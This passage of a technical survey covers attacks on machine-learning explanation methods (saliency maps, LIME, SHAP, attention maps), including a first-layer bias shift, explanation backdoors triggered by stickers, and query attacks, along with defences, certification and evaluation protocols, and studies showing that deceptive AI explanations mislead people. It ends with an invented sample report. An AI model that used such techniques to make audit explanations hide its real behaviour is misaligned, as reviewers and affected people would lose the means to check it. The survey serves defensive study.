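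Two of the three generators made LIME considerably harder to deceive on COMPAS, a set of criminal records, and on German Credit, a set of loan applications. The third made it easier. SHAP was most robust with a generator built from random decision trees, but still less robust than the improved LIME. On Communities and Crime, which has 100 features, the generators didn't help LIME much. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspect this is because many of those features are population shares that must add up to 100%, a rule that the generators don't capture but an attacker's model can learn.

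Realistic sampling also considerably changed LIME's explanations of models that hadn't been manipulated, but it hardly changed SHAP's. A reviewer needs data to train a generator, so the two researchers want the law to give inspectors access to the training data of sensitive models.

### A shift hidden in the first layer

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed integrated-gradients maps without any retraining. They added the same vector $m$ to every input and changed the bias $b$ of each unit in the first layer, whose weights are $w$, to cancel it:

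$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b$$

The layers after the first receive the same numbers as before, so the outputs and the simple gradient map don't change. Baniecki and Biecek list this as an attack on the input, but the attacker must also control the model, because otherwise the shift could change the predictions.

A one-pixel model shows how shifting the inputs can change an integrated-gradients score without changing the output. Let $f_1(x) = 2x$, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). At $x = 0.5$ the output is 1, and the score measured from a reference input of zero is also 1. Shifting the pixel values by −1 makes them run from −1 to 0, and $f_2(x) = 2x + 2$ compensates for the shift. The same grey pixel is now −0.5 and the output is still 1, but the score measured from zero is −1 because zero now means white instead of black. If the reference is black in both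 versions, the score is 1 both times.

Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern in a network that classifies handwritten digits. They also added a fixed picture to every image, first a checkered box and then a drawing of a cat, and adjusted the network's biases to cancel it. The integrated-gradients maps then showed traces of the added picture with a zero reference and even with a black one, a uniform image set to the lowest pixel value.

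A reviewer can avoid this problem by using an actual image as the reference and preprocessing it the same way as the input. The shift then moves the reference and the input equally, so it doesn't affect the map. To do this, the reviewer needs access to the preprocessing code as well as the weights.

### Checking a supplied model

A reviewer should find out who trained the model, who has changed it since, and whether any of them would benefit from a particular explanation. The reviewer should also find out who produces the maps because, as Noppel and Wressnegger point out, an attacker who controls the whole system can take predictions from one model and explanations from another. A reviewer who holds the weights can rule this out by computing both from the same copy, then confirming that the deployed model matches that copy.

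If the training data are available, someone independent of the supplier can train a model of the same design and compare its maps with the supplied model's. An honest bank could easily fail this test if only one model is retrained, because maps also differ between models that nobody has manipulated. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) trained networks on the German Credit dataset with different random starting points or with one training record left out. Networks of similar accuracy shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features.

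Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, found a similar problem with SHAP and integrated gradients. They trained a simple classifier to tell which of two networks had produced an explanation, and scored consistency from 100% if the classifier can only guess to 0% if it is always right. For networks of the same design trained on chest X-rays, the average consistency was about 33%, which corresponds to a classifier that is right roughly five times in six. This measure is strict, because the classifier can tell networks apart by a small but regular difference that no doctor would notice. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) reports that attention maps vary between training runs in much the same way as gradient maps.

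The reviewer therefore needs several independent models, and should check whether the supplied model's maps differ from the independent models' maps by more than those maps differ from one another. Comparing larger regions over many inputs may work better than comparing single pixels. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) analyses region scores across whole sets of images, and its correlations stayed stable when the networks were retrained from different starting points.

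If a biased model's maps imitate those of a fair model, they will match the maps of an independent model that is fair, so the reviewer should also test the model's behaviour directly with realistic inputs. In the loan example, switching an applicant's gender but not their income or tax changes the score by 1.8 in both the original and the altered model. The bank can't hide this difference without changing how it treats real applicants.

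Tests on ordinary inputs can miss a backdoor, a change to the model that takes effect only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Baniecki and Biecek describe a network whose Grad-CAM maps are normal unless the picture contains a small sticker, and they found no defence that clearly addresses such attacks. Further training on trusted data, combined with removing some of the network's units, can erase backdoors that change predictions. Noppel and Wressnegger expect this to erase backdoors that change explanations too, but they say it is unclear whether it works when the backdoor leaves predictions unchanged.

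## Defences and what each assumes the attacker knows

Most published defences address attackers who alter a model's inputs, which can happen even when the reviewer trusts the model. A defence can keep the explanation method secret, smooth sharp changes in the gradient, prove a limit on how much the explanation map can change, or restrict what a service returns.

A defence should be judged mainly by how it performs against an adaptive attacker, who knows which defence is in use and designs the attack around it. Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, warn that similar defences used to protect predictions failed against adaptive attackers.

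### Hiding or mixing the explanation method

An attacker who prepares an image to change one kind of map may fail if the user looks at another. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, tested this on VGG-16 with 100 ImageNet photographs. They gave the attacker the network's weights and used the targeted attack of Dombrowski and colleagues. When they altered images to make their guided-backpropagation maps resemble a chosen target, the LRP maps of the same images usually moved much less towards that target. They conclude that attacks carry over poorly between explanation methods.

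Keeping the explanation method secret protects the user only until the attacker learns or guesses it. Few methods are in common use, and an attacker with the model's weights could target several at once.

Rieger and Hansen's main defence is to scale each method's map to add up to one and then average the maps. It doesn't depend on secrecy. If an attack changes only one of three maps, the average moves a third as far as that map. An adaptive attacker would target the average, so they also tested an attack on it by someone who knew that it gave equal weight to simple gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP. The table shows how much closer each attack brought the map to its target, with zero meaning no progress.

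| Map attacked | Gain in correlation with the target | Gain in overlap of the top 10% of pixels | Mean squared change in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.0027 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.0110 |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.0047 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.0102 |
| Average of three methods | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.0013 |

The average resisted best, but a gain of 0.54 in correlation is still large. The average was hardly better than the simple gradient alone when measured by mean squared error between maps. The attack on the average also altered the images least, which Rieger and Hansen take as further evidence of robustness. It could equally mean that the attack stopped early and would have come closer to the target if it had changed the images as much as in the other rows. A fair comparison would change the images by the same amount in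 each attack.

In another test, the attacker tried to clear a central square covering a quarter of the picture. The attack cut that square's share of the average map's total score from 37% to 5%, so a user would still see a nearly empty centre. The average map kept about 14% of the original share, compared with 1% to 6% for the single methods.

Honest users lose little accuracy when explanations are averaged across methods. In *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, Rieger and Hansen (2019) removed regions from images in order of their scores and measured how quickly the network's output fell. On all five networks, an average of five methods did at least as well as the best single method. But users lose the completeness check that integrated gradients provide. Rieger and Hansen also propose a second average that gives less weight to pixels on which the methods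 disagree. They left it out of their attack tests because its formula is awkward to optimise, which makes this average harder both to attack and to evaluate.

Other results suggest that attacks sometimes transfer from one explanation method to another. According to Baniecki and Biecek, Zifan Wang and colleagues (2020) treated transfer between gradient-based methods as a threat and trained networks that were less susceptible to it. X-Shift also appears to transfer to other kinds of map, but this evidence is weaker because Babadi and Karimipour show it only in example pictures.

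Babadi and Karimipour measured transfer between models by preparing images on one version of CLIP and computing the same kind of heatmap on another. The table gives the intersection over union of the top patches, where lower values mean a bigger change.

| Prepared on | Tested on ViT-B/16 | Tested on ViT-B/32 | Tested on ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
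| ViT-L/14 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.47 |

Images prepared on ViT-B/32 changed the heatmaps of ViT-B/16 almost as much as images prepared on ViT-B/16 itself. Images prepared on ViT-L/14 had little effect on ViT-B/32, where about 92% of the top patches stayed in place. The table has no comparison with random noise, so some of the change may not be due to the attack. The three models are also closely related, so the results apply better to an attacker who has a close variant of the hidden model than to one who trains a substitute from scratch.

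### Smoothing the map

Dombrowski and colleagues proved a limit on how much a gradient map can change, and this limit shrinks as the network's activation functions become smoother. Their defence, β-smoothing, uses the original network for the prediction but computes the map on a copy with softplus in place of ReLU. They recommend a softplus $\beta$ of around 1, much lower than the values attackers use to imitate ReLU.

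SmoothGrad has a similar effect because it averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. A ReLU unit's slope is either 0 or 1, so its average slope over the noisy copies is the share of copies in which the unit is on. That share rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the unit's input increases, as the slope of softplus does. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the two defences are equivalent for a one-layer network and a particular bell-shaped noise distribution. For deeper networks, they only observe that the maps look alike. In the two-input max model, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, the small change that reverses the gradient map moves the SmoothGrad score of $x_1$ only from 0.53 to 0.47.

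Both defences work well against an attacker who doesn't expect smoothing. Dombrowski and colleagues took images prepared against ordinary maps and found that gradually lowering $\beta$ brought back the original explanation for every method they tested. Adding more noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect.

They also tested an adaptive attacker, who ran 100 targeted attacks directly on the smoothed maps. These maps ended up less similar to their targets than ordinary maps did, although the images had changed as much or more. The two defences gave about the same protection. β-smoothing needs much less computation because it takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad takes one of each for every noisy copy of the image, and typically uses 10 to 50 copies.

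The adaptive test of β-smoothing was weaker than it looks, so some of the apparent protection may come from shorter attacks. For the simple gradient, the attacker took 500 steps instead of the 1,500 used against the ordinary map, with a learning rate a quarter as large. Only the attacks on LRP used as many steps as before. The evidence for SmoothGrad is stronger because those attacks kept all 1,500 steps and used a higher learning rate.

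Rieger and Hansen object that β-smoothing explains a different network from the one that made the prediction, which they think defeats the purpose of an explanation. This objection matters more to an engineer looking for sharp local variation, which smoothing hides, than to a doctor who wants a stable reason.

### Training the network for steadier maps

A developer can instead reduce the variation in the network itself. The method of Jiefeng Chen and colleagues (2019) adds a penalty to the training loss for the largest change that an attacker could make to the integrated-gradients map. Wicker and colleagues adapted it to the simple gradient:

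$$\mathcal{L} = \ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \alpha \max_{\delta}\, \lVert \nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) \rVert_1$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $y$ is the correct label, $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty, and no pixel may change by more than a fixed limit. For each training image, the training procedure runs a ten-step simulated attack to find a harmful $\delta$, then adjusts the weights to reduce its effect. The search needs second derivatives, so the network uses softplus during training.

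Other methods avoid simulating a full attack. According to Baniecki and Biecek, Zifan Wang and colleagues penalised differences between the maps of neighbouring inputs, and Dombrowski and colleagues, in a 2022 paper, penalised an estimate of the size of the Hessian. A later method penalises changes in the gradient's direction rather than its length, which suits maps scaled to add up to one because the scaling removes the length.

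These defences don't rely on secrecy, so a fair test gives the attacker the retrained weights. Wicker and colleagues attacked small networks trained with several of these penalties, on handwritten digits and chest X-rays, and found that all the penalties gave some protection. For the digits, however, they limited the attacker to changes of 0.0125 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 3 levels out of 255). They set the limit this low so that the older methods would show some benefit. The simulated attacks used in training may also miss changes that a longer search would find.

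Retraining can lower accuracy, particularly with a heavy penalty. In the extreme case the network becomes linear and can no longer solve most hard problems. Training a network to keep its predictions steady also makes its explanations steadier. In the chest X-ray experiment, though, this left the gradient about a hundred times as much room to change as training aimed at the explanations did.

### Proving a limit on the change

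A guarantee covers every change to the input up to a stated size, including those made by an adaptive attacker with full access. Wicker and colleagues obtain one by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. They start from the range of values each pixel could take, work out the resulting range for every unit in the network, and run backpropagation on these ranges.

Suppose the permitted changes let one ReLU unit's input vary from 0.2 to 0.8 and another's from −0.3 to 0.5. The first unit is always on, so its slope is 1. The second may be on or off, so its slope lies between 0 and 1. If a pixel affects the output through these two units with weights of 2 and 3, the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel must lie between 2 and 5.

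To rule out a targeted attack, the method picks the value in each pixel's range that is closest to the attacker's target. If even the resulting map is too far from the target to count as a success, no permitted change can succeed. The calculation takes about as much computation as four ordinary forward passes. However, the ranges may be wider than the true ones. For example, a standard chest X-ray network resisted the actual attacks well, but the method could guarantee almost nothing about it. Wicker and colleagues therefore add the total width of the ranges to the training loss.

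Their networks and images were small:

| | What the experiments covered |
|---|---|
| Networks for images | Two fully connected layers, or two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer |
| Images | 28 by 28 pixels, in grey or colour |
| Limit on each pixel in the medical tests | 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 6 levels out of 255 |
| Loss of accuracy | 3% on chest X-rays, 5% on skin images, 20% on blood cells |

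One method has been used to prove, for a fully connected network on handwritten digits, that no image could move the explanation into a corner. This is probably easier than it sounds, because the corners of these images are nearly always blank and a network loses little by ignoring them. The method doesn't handle pooling or batch normalisation, which are common in image networks, and it doesn't scale to VGG-16. It also requires each layer to be a weighted sum followed by an activation function, which excludes a transformer's attention layers.

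Adding random noise makes guarantees possible for much larger networks. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, reduce each map to two categories, such as the top 30% of pixels and the rest. They compute the map for 100 noisy copies of the image and certify a pixel if a statistical test shows that it falls in the same category with a probability above $\tau$. The certified category then can't change while the total change to the image has a length below

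$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, $R$ is 0.10.

That is a very small change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it allows changing about 650 of the 150,528 values in a colour photograph by one level out of 255. An attack that changes every value by 8 levels, as Ghorbani and colleagues allowed, has a length of about 12, while the largest radius tested was 0.22.

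Even at a radius of 0.10, almost no pixels qualified for a guarantee with integrated gradients computed at the input. Simple gradient maps did about as badly. LRP did much better, and RISE, which averages the model's outputs over thousands of randomly masked copies of the image, did best. RISE also did well on the transformer ViT-B/16, where gradient-based methods again did poorly. A missing guarantee doesn't prove that an attack of that size would succeed, but a service using integrated gradients can guarantee its users very little.

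A high share of certified pixels can also be misleading. When Anani and colleagues computed simple gradients at the last layer of convolutional networks, most pixels were certified, but only because the maps were nearly constant grids that gave no useful information about the picture.

Users who want a guarantee get a map with three categories (important, unimportant and uncertain) instead of exact scores. They also have to compute 100 maps per image. With RISE, which used 6,000 masks per map, that means running the model 600,000 times per image.

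*Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defends attention maps by adding noise to the image, removing it with a diffusion model (a network trained to clean up noisy images) and passing the result to the transformer. Hu and colleagues prove that, for input changes up to a certain size, a minimum share of the $k$ highest attention scores stays in the top $k$ and the prediction probabilities stay close. They suggest repeating the process as many as 100,000 times for greater robustness, which would take about 17 minutes per image at 100 runs a second. Anani and colleagues didn't include attention maps among their 12 methods, but their technique needs only the finished map, so a service could also apply it to attention rollout.

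Some newer certificates give weaker guarantees. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, argue that earlier methods smooth the classifier too heavily and give overly cautious results. They propose a probabilistic guarantee that works with any explanation method and needs only mild smoothing. This is useful against accidental changes, but an attacker would look for the rare exceptions. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) proposes a joint certificate for a prediction and its explanation. The certificate assumes that new inputs resemble past data, apart from a limited shift, and an attacker may deliberately choose an input that doesn't. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey still listed certified explanations among the field's open problems.

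### Limiting what a service returns

An attacker who can only query the model depends on the service for feedback. The next table shows how four limits would affect the query attacks described earlier.

| Limit | What it blocks or slows | What still works | What honest users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | AttaXAI, the genetic search and eXIAA as published | A substitute model, or rebuilding maps from scores | The explanation |
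| A coarser map | Estimating how to change the map from two complete gradients | Trial-and-error search against the coarse map | Fine detail |
| Rounded scores | Estimating gradients from tiny changes | Larger changes, or searches that use returned maps | Small differences in confidence |
| A query limit | Long searches | Word swaps, eXIAA or a substitute model | Heavy legitimate use |

The studies behind these attacks didn't test the limits against an adaptive attacker, so the table is based on what each attack needs. None of the limits affects someone who already has the weights.

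A system can show the radiologist the map without showing it to whoever supplies the image. An attacker using eXIAA, the one-step attack by Pesce and colleagues, would then have to take the map the attack needs from a substitute model.

A coarser map may be harder to change as well as less informative. Anani and colleagues could generally certify more pixels when they computed maps at a network's last layer, where the resolution is much lower, although several of the coarse methods did poorly on ViT-B/16. This is only indirect evidence about query attacks.

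There is more evidence for rounding or distorting the scores, but it comes from attacks on predictions, not explanations. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) tests defences against two adaptive attacks, one of which repeats each query and averages the answers. If a service adds independent random noise to its scores, averaging 100 repeats reduces the noise to a tenth. The paper's own defence, GCD, withstood both attacks in the tests. It distorts the scores in a consistent direction, which averaging doesn't remove. Rounding is also consistent, but an attacker can reduce its effect by adding a little noise to the image before each query and averaging the answers. If the service returns exact maps, an attacker can use those to guide the search and need the scores only to check that the prediction hasn't changed.

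A limit of 1,000 queries a day would make AttaXAI's full search take 50 days, unless the attacker opened more accounts. The limit wouldn't stop the word-swapping attack, which needs no more than 1,000 queries for a 20-word sentence. Baniecki and Biecek found no defence that clearly addressed that attack.

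## Running a test and reading its result

An evaluator can try to change a system's explanation maps to find out how easily an attacker could. The result depends on which attacker the evaluator imitates and how much the input may change, so the evaluator has to decide both before the first attack.

1. State who the attacker is, what they can see and what they can change. If the system has a defence, assume the attacker knows about it.
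2. Fix the explanation method and all its settings.
3. Set limits on the change to the input and to the output, and decide what counts as a successful attack.
4. Measure how much random noise changes the map within those limits.
5. Run the strongest attack available to someone with the attacker's access.
6. Repeat the test with full access, as a worst case.
7. Report all the results together, including the failures.

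The next table suggests attacks for step 5.

| What the attacker has | Attack to run |
|---|---|
| The weights | Gradient descent on the input from several random starting points, with softplus in place of ReLU during the search |
| Scores and maps | The two-map shortcut if the maps include signs, otherwise a trial-and-error search, and in both cases a substitute model as well |
| Scores only | Inputs prepared on a substitute, plus a direct search if the map is from LIME or SHAP |
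| No queries | Inputs prepared on a substitute, with no feedback |

Step 6 matters even if the real attacker will never see the weights, because it shows how much of the system's safety depends on keeping them secret and whether a query attack failed only because its search was weak. The evaluator needs the owner's cooperation for this step. If the owner refuses, the report should say that nobody has tested the worst case.

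### Settings and limits

The settings include the class the map explains, the reference input and number of steps for integrated gradients, the layers and heads for an attention map, and how the software scales the scores. For LIME, they also include the random seed and the number of samples. *SAM* (2020) reports that changing LIME's seed alone noticeably changes its maps, so an evaluator who doesn't fix the seed could mistake this variation for the effect of an attack.

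A limit on the input alone isn't enough. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, added noise of up to 0.05 per pixel to an image, and the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. At 0.06 it misclassified 85%. A map that changes along with the label is no evidence of an unstable explanation, so the evaluator should discard those copies. Kiourti and her co-authors count two inputs as similar only if

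$$\lVert \tilde{x} - x \rVert_2 \le \rho \quad\text{and}\quad |F_y(\tilde{x}) - F_y(x)| \le \delta$$

where $F_y$ is the score for the predicted class before the softmax. In their experiments $\delta$ was 5, which is very loose. With two classes and scores of 5 and 0, a drop of 5 takes the model's confidence from 99% to 50%. A limit on the change in every class probability is easier to understand and closer to what a user would notice.

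The result also depends on how much the attack is allowed to change the input, so a test at a single limit is incomplete. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) tests each method at limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 and reports four measures of the change in the map.

A test's description also needs to say whether each image gets its own random noise pattern or all images share one. In one test of integrated gradients on handwritten digits, 75% of the top 100 pixels stayed in the top 100 with separate patterns, but only 59% did with a shared one. On flower photographs, 82% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed with separate patterns and 93% with a shared one. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) report these figures in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* and argue that common measures make maps look more fragile than they are.

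A few random changes to an image don't reliably show what an attacker could do. *FRInGe* (2026) measures the stability of maps with ten random changes per image and keeps the largest effect, but it describes the result as an approximation, not the exact worst case. If 1% of the permitted changes would transform a map, ten random changes have about a 10% chance of including one of them. The noise test should therefore use as many tries as the attack, as in the comparison by Huang and colleagues.

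### When a map shifts by one pixel

Suppose all the score in a 5 by 5 pixel map is in three pixels, in column 2, rows 2 to 4. If an input change moves this bright line to column 3, none of the old top three pixels are among the new top three, so the top-$k$ overlap is zero. The overlap would also be zero if the line moved to column 5, although a viewer would see a very different change.

Kamath and his co-authors propose a measure called LENS that allows for local shifts. Let $S_k$ be the top $k$ pixels before the change and $T_k$ the top $k$ after it. $N_w(S_k)$ contains every pixel within $w$ rows and columns of a pixel in $S_k$. The measure has two versions, depending on which map gets the tolerance:

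$$\frac{|N_w(S_k) \cap T_k|}{k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{|S_k \cap N_w(T_k)|}{k}$$

The table applies them to the small map with a tolerance of one pixel. Both versions give the same result in every row.

| Where the three bright pixels end up | Top-3 overlap | Overlap with tolerance | Movement of the map's centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column 3, rows 2 to 4 | 0% | 100% | 1 pixel |
| Column 5, rows 2 to 4 | 0% | 0% | 3 pixels |
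| Two left-hand corners and the middle of the grid | 0% | 100% | 0.33 pixels |

With the tolerance, the measure separates the small shift from the large one. Its weakness is that it also gives a perfect score to the last row, where the line has broken up into three scattered pixels.

Kamath and colleagues measured how much random noise changed a ResNet50 network's maps on ImageNet. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause wrong predictions.

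| Map | Training | Top-1,000 overlap | With a tolerance of 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | Ordinary | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| DeepLIFT | Ordinary | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | Ordinary | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| Simple gradient | Adversarial | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | Adversarial | 0.19 | 0.73 |

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Adversarial training made integrated gradients less stable when measured by top-1,000 overlap, but slightly more stable when measured with the tolerance.

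The tolerance also raises the score that two unrelated maps would get by chance, so the higher figures are weaker evidence that the maps agree. Each image is 227 by 227 pixels (51,529 in total), and a tolerance of 3 gives each top pixel a window of 49 pixels. If the top 1,000 pixels were scattered at random, their windows would cover about 61% of the image. Two unrelated maps would then score about 0.61 with the tolerance and 0.02 without it. Real maps have clusters of high scores, so their chance level is probably lower. An evaluator can measure it by comparing the maps of unrelated images.

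The same problem affects the paper's results for actual attacks. After the top-$k$ attack of Ghorbani and colleagues, the overlap for integrated gradients on handwritten digits was about 40%, and allowing a tolerance of one pixel raised it above 90%. Kamath and his co-authors conclude that the attack mostly caused local changes. That may be right, but on images this small, randomly scattered top pixels would overlap by about 68% with the same tolerance.

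They also propose spreading out the top pixels by ruling out the neighbours of every pixel already chosen. For one flower photograph, this and a tolerance of two pixels raised the overlap from 0.14 to 0.95. But that tolerance puts a 25-pixel window around each top pixel, and 1,000 such windows could cover all 16,384 pixels in the photograph, so even unrelated maps could have a high overlap.

The paper's survey of human viewers provides little support for the new measure, LENS. Participants saw a picture with its original map and a map altered by noise or an attack, and 70.37% of the results agreed with LENS, compared with 29.63% for top-$k$ overlap. But three of the four possible answers counted in favour of LENS. Viewers could say that the maps were the same, that they were different but both related to the picture, or that they preferred the altered map. Only a preference for the original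 map counted in favour of top-$k$ overlap. If all four answers were equally likely, 75% of the results would agree with LENS.

Top-$k$ overlap is therefore too strict about small shifts, and a tolerant measure can be far too lenient. A report should give both measures, the chance level for each, and how far the map's centre moved. Of the three measures Ghorbani and colleagues compared, movement of the centre best matched the changes people could see, but the scattered pixels in the small example show that it can also fail.

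### Other misleading scores

A map can have a low squared error without looking like its target. Suppose an attacker wants the three-pixel line in column 2, with a score of one third for each pixel. A uniform grey map, with 0.04 for every pixel, has a mean squared error of 0.012, while a map with the same line one column to the right has an error of 0.027. The grey map is closer by this measure but has no visible pattern, whereas the shifted line would probably convince most people. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues acknowledge that low error doesn't guarantee a visual match for their own attack, AttaXAI, and list a better measure of success as an open problem.

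Comparing maps with the outline of an object can also miss a change in the maps. In *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability*, Nur and Sadat (2024) used ordinary attacks on a network's predictions, which cut its accuracy from 89.94% to 58.73% and 45.50%. The overlap between the maps and the outlines hardly changed, and Nur and Sadat suggest that their measures may not be sensitive enough. If a map highlights a dog's head before an attack and its hind legs afterwards, its overlap with the whole dog can stay the same, so the evaluator should compare the two maps directly.

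Even a truly stable map may be a poor explanation. Kiourti and colleagues tested this by removing random sets of pixels and checking whether the drop in the model's score matched those pixels' total importance on the map. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but did worst on this check, while integrated gradients were less stable but did better. A stability test should include a check like this.

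### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

ReLU's zero second derivative can make a fragile network look perfectly robust. If the evaluator doesn't replace ReLU with softplus during the search, an attack on a simple gradient map never moves the input, and the test records no change even where random noise would reverse the map. If random noise changes the map more than the attack does, the evaluator should suspect a faulty attack before concluding that the map is robust.

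Several checks can expose a broken attack:

- The gradient that the attack follows should not be zero, or nearly zero, for most inputs.
- The attack should succeed almost every time once the limit on the input is very large.
- A larger limit or more steps should never make the best result worse.
- An attack with full access should do at least as well as one that uses only queries.

If any check fails, the evaluator should repair the attack and run it again.

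A query attack can also fail because its budget was too small. Vitrack Tamam et al. say nobody can yet predict whether an attack like AttaXAI will succeed or how many queries it will need. An evaluator should therefore report the result at several budgets. If the attack is still improving when the queries run out, its measured success rate is only a lower bound on what it could achieve with more. A plateau is better evidence that the explanation is hard to change, but this particular search may have got stuck.

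The same caution applies to attacks on a new measure. Kamath and his co-authors rewrote the top-$k$ attack to lower the tolerant overlap directly, but the new version did worse than the old one. They conclude that attacking such measures may require fundamentally different ideas. Until someone has tried those ideas, the failure is weak evidence that the maps are safe.

### Whether altered explanations deceive people

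A large change in a map does harm only if it changes what someone believes or does. Most evidence on this comes from explanations that researchers altered without changing the input.

Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, showed people film reviews that a model had classified as positive or negative, with a map of the words that supported the label. In some cases the researchers reversed the label and showed the map for the false one. They recruited 200 people and excluded those who answered too quickly or always gave the same answer, which left 140 people and 3,500 answers. Participants rated how much they agreed that the label was correct on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.74 for the model's real labels and 3.58 for the reversed ones, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.008).

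Participants were evidently poor at spotting the false labels, but the study doesn't show that the maps caused this, because nobody saw a false label without a map. The model was also right about only 87% of reviews, so reversing its labels made some of them correct. That would narrow the gap between the two averages even if participants judged every review well.

A later experiment separated the effect of a deceptive explanation from that of a deceptive label. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), 1,192 people rated their belief in news headlines before and after an AI system labeled each one true or false. Some saw only a deceptive label, and others saw the label with a deceptive explanation. The explanations made the deception more convincing, but they were written sentences, which can contain an argument for a conclusion, unlike a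 heatmap.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,150 people had to learn to predict an image classifier's decisions. One group trained with explanation maps, another with no maps, and a third with maps that showed only which parts of the picture were eye-catching. The third group's uninformative maps made people worse at predicting the classifier than having no map. This is the most relevant evidence that a bad map can do harm, although no attacker designed those maps to mislead.

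An evaluator can run a small study modelled on *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), which showed 60 pairs of images and maps in random order to 65 graduate students. It didn't reveal which network had produced each map, and it asked whether the explanation was sufficient and whether they trusted the classification. To test for deception, the evaluator should mix original, noisy and attacked images and ask for a decision, such as where to take a biopsy. Each participant should see only one version of an image, because a real victim has no original to compare it with.

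### A sample report

This example is illustrative. The service, the tests and all the numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Service | Classifies photographs of skin lesions and returns class probabilities and an integrated-gradients map without signs |
| Attacker | Uploads photographs, can send 50,000 queries per image, doesn't have the weights |
| Map settings | Predicted class, black reference input, 100 steps, scores scaled to add up to one; attacker knows all of these |
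| Limit on the input | 4 levels out of 255 per pixel |
| Limit on the output | Same label, and no class probability changes by more than 0.02 |
| Success | The map's centre moves by at least 22 pixels, a tenth of the picture's width, within both limits |
| Images | 200, each 224 by 224 pixels |

The averages in the results include only images that stayed within both limits. An image that broke a limit counts as a failed attack.

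| Test | Within limits | Top-1,000 overlap | With 3-pixel tolerance | Movement of centre | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps of unrelated images, for comparison | – | 3% | 46% | 41 pixels | – |
| One random change | 197 | 38% | 81% | 4 pixels | 0 |
| Best of 50,000 random changes | 200 | 33% | 78% | 7 pixels | 2 |
| Trial-and-error search, 50,000 queries | 200 | 27% | 72% | 13 pixels | 31 |
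| Prepared on a substitute model | 183 | 30% | 75% | 10 pixels | 22 |
| Full access | 200 | 11% | 55% | 34 pixels | 164 |

In one check, with the input limit raised to 64 levels, the full-access attack succeeded on all 200 images. In a second check, the query search had 26 successes after 40,000 queries and 31 after 50,000, so it was still improving when it stopped.

In a check with people, 12 dermatologists each chose a biopsy site on a mixed set of images. They chose a site outside the lesion for 4% of the original images, 5% of the noisy ones and 38% of those that the full-access attack had successfully altered.

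An outsider with 50,000 queries can move the map on at least 16% of images, compared with 1% for random changes given the same number of tries. Someone with the weights can move it on 82%. The clinic should not use the map to choose a biopsy site when someone outside the clinic supplies the photograph. The owner should repeat the test with a larger query budget.
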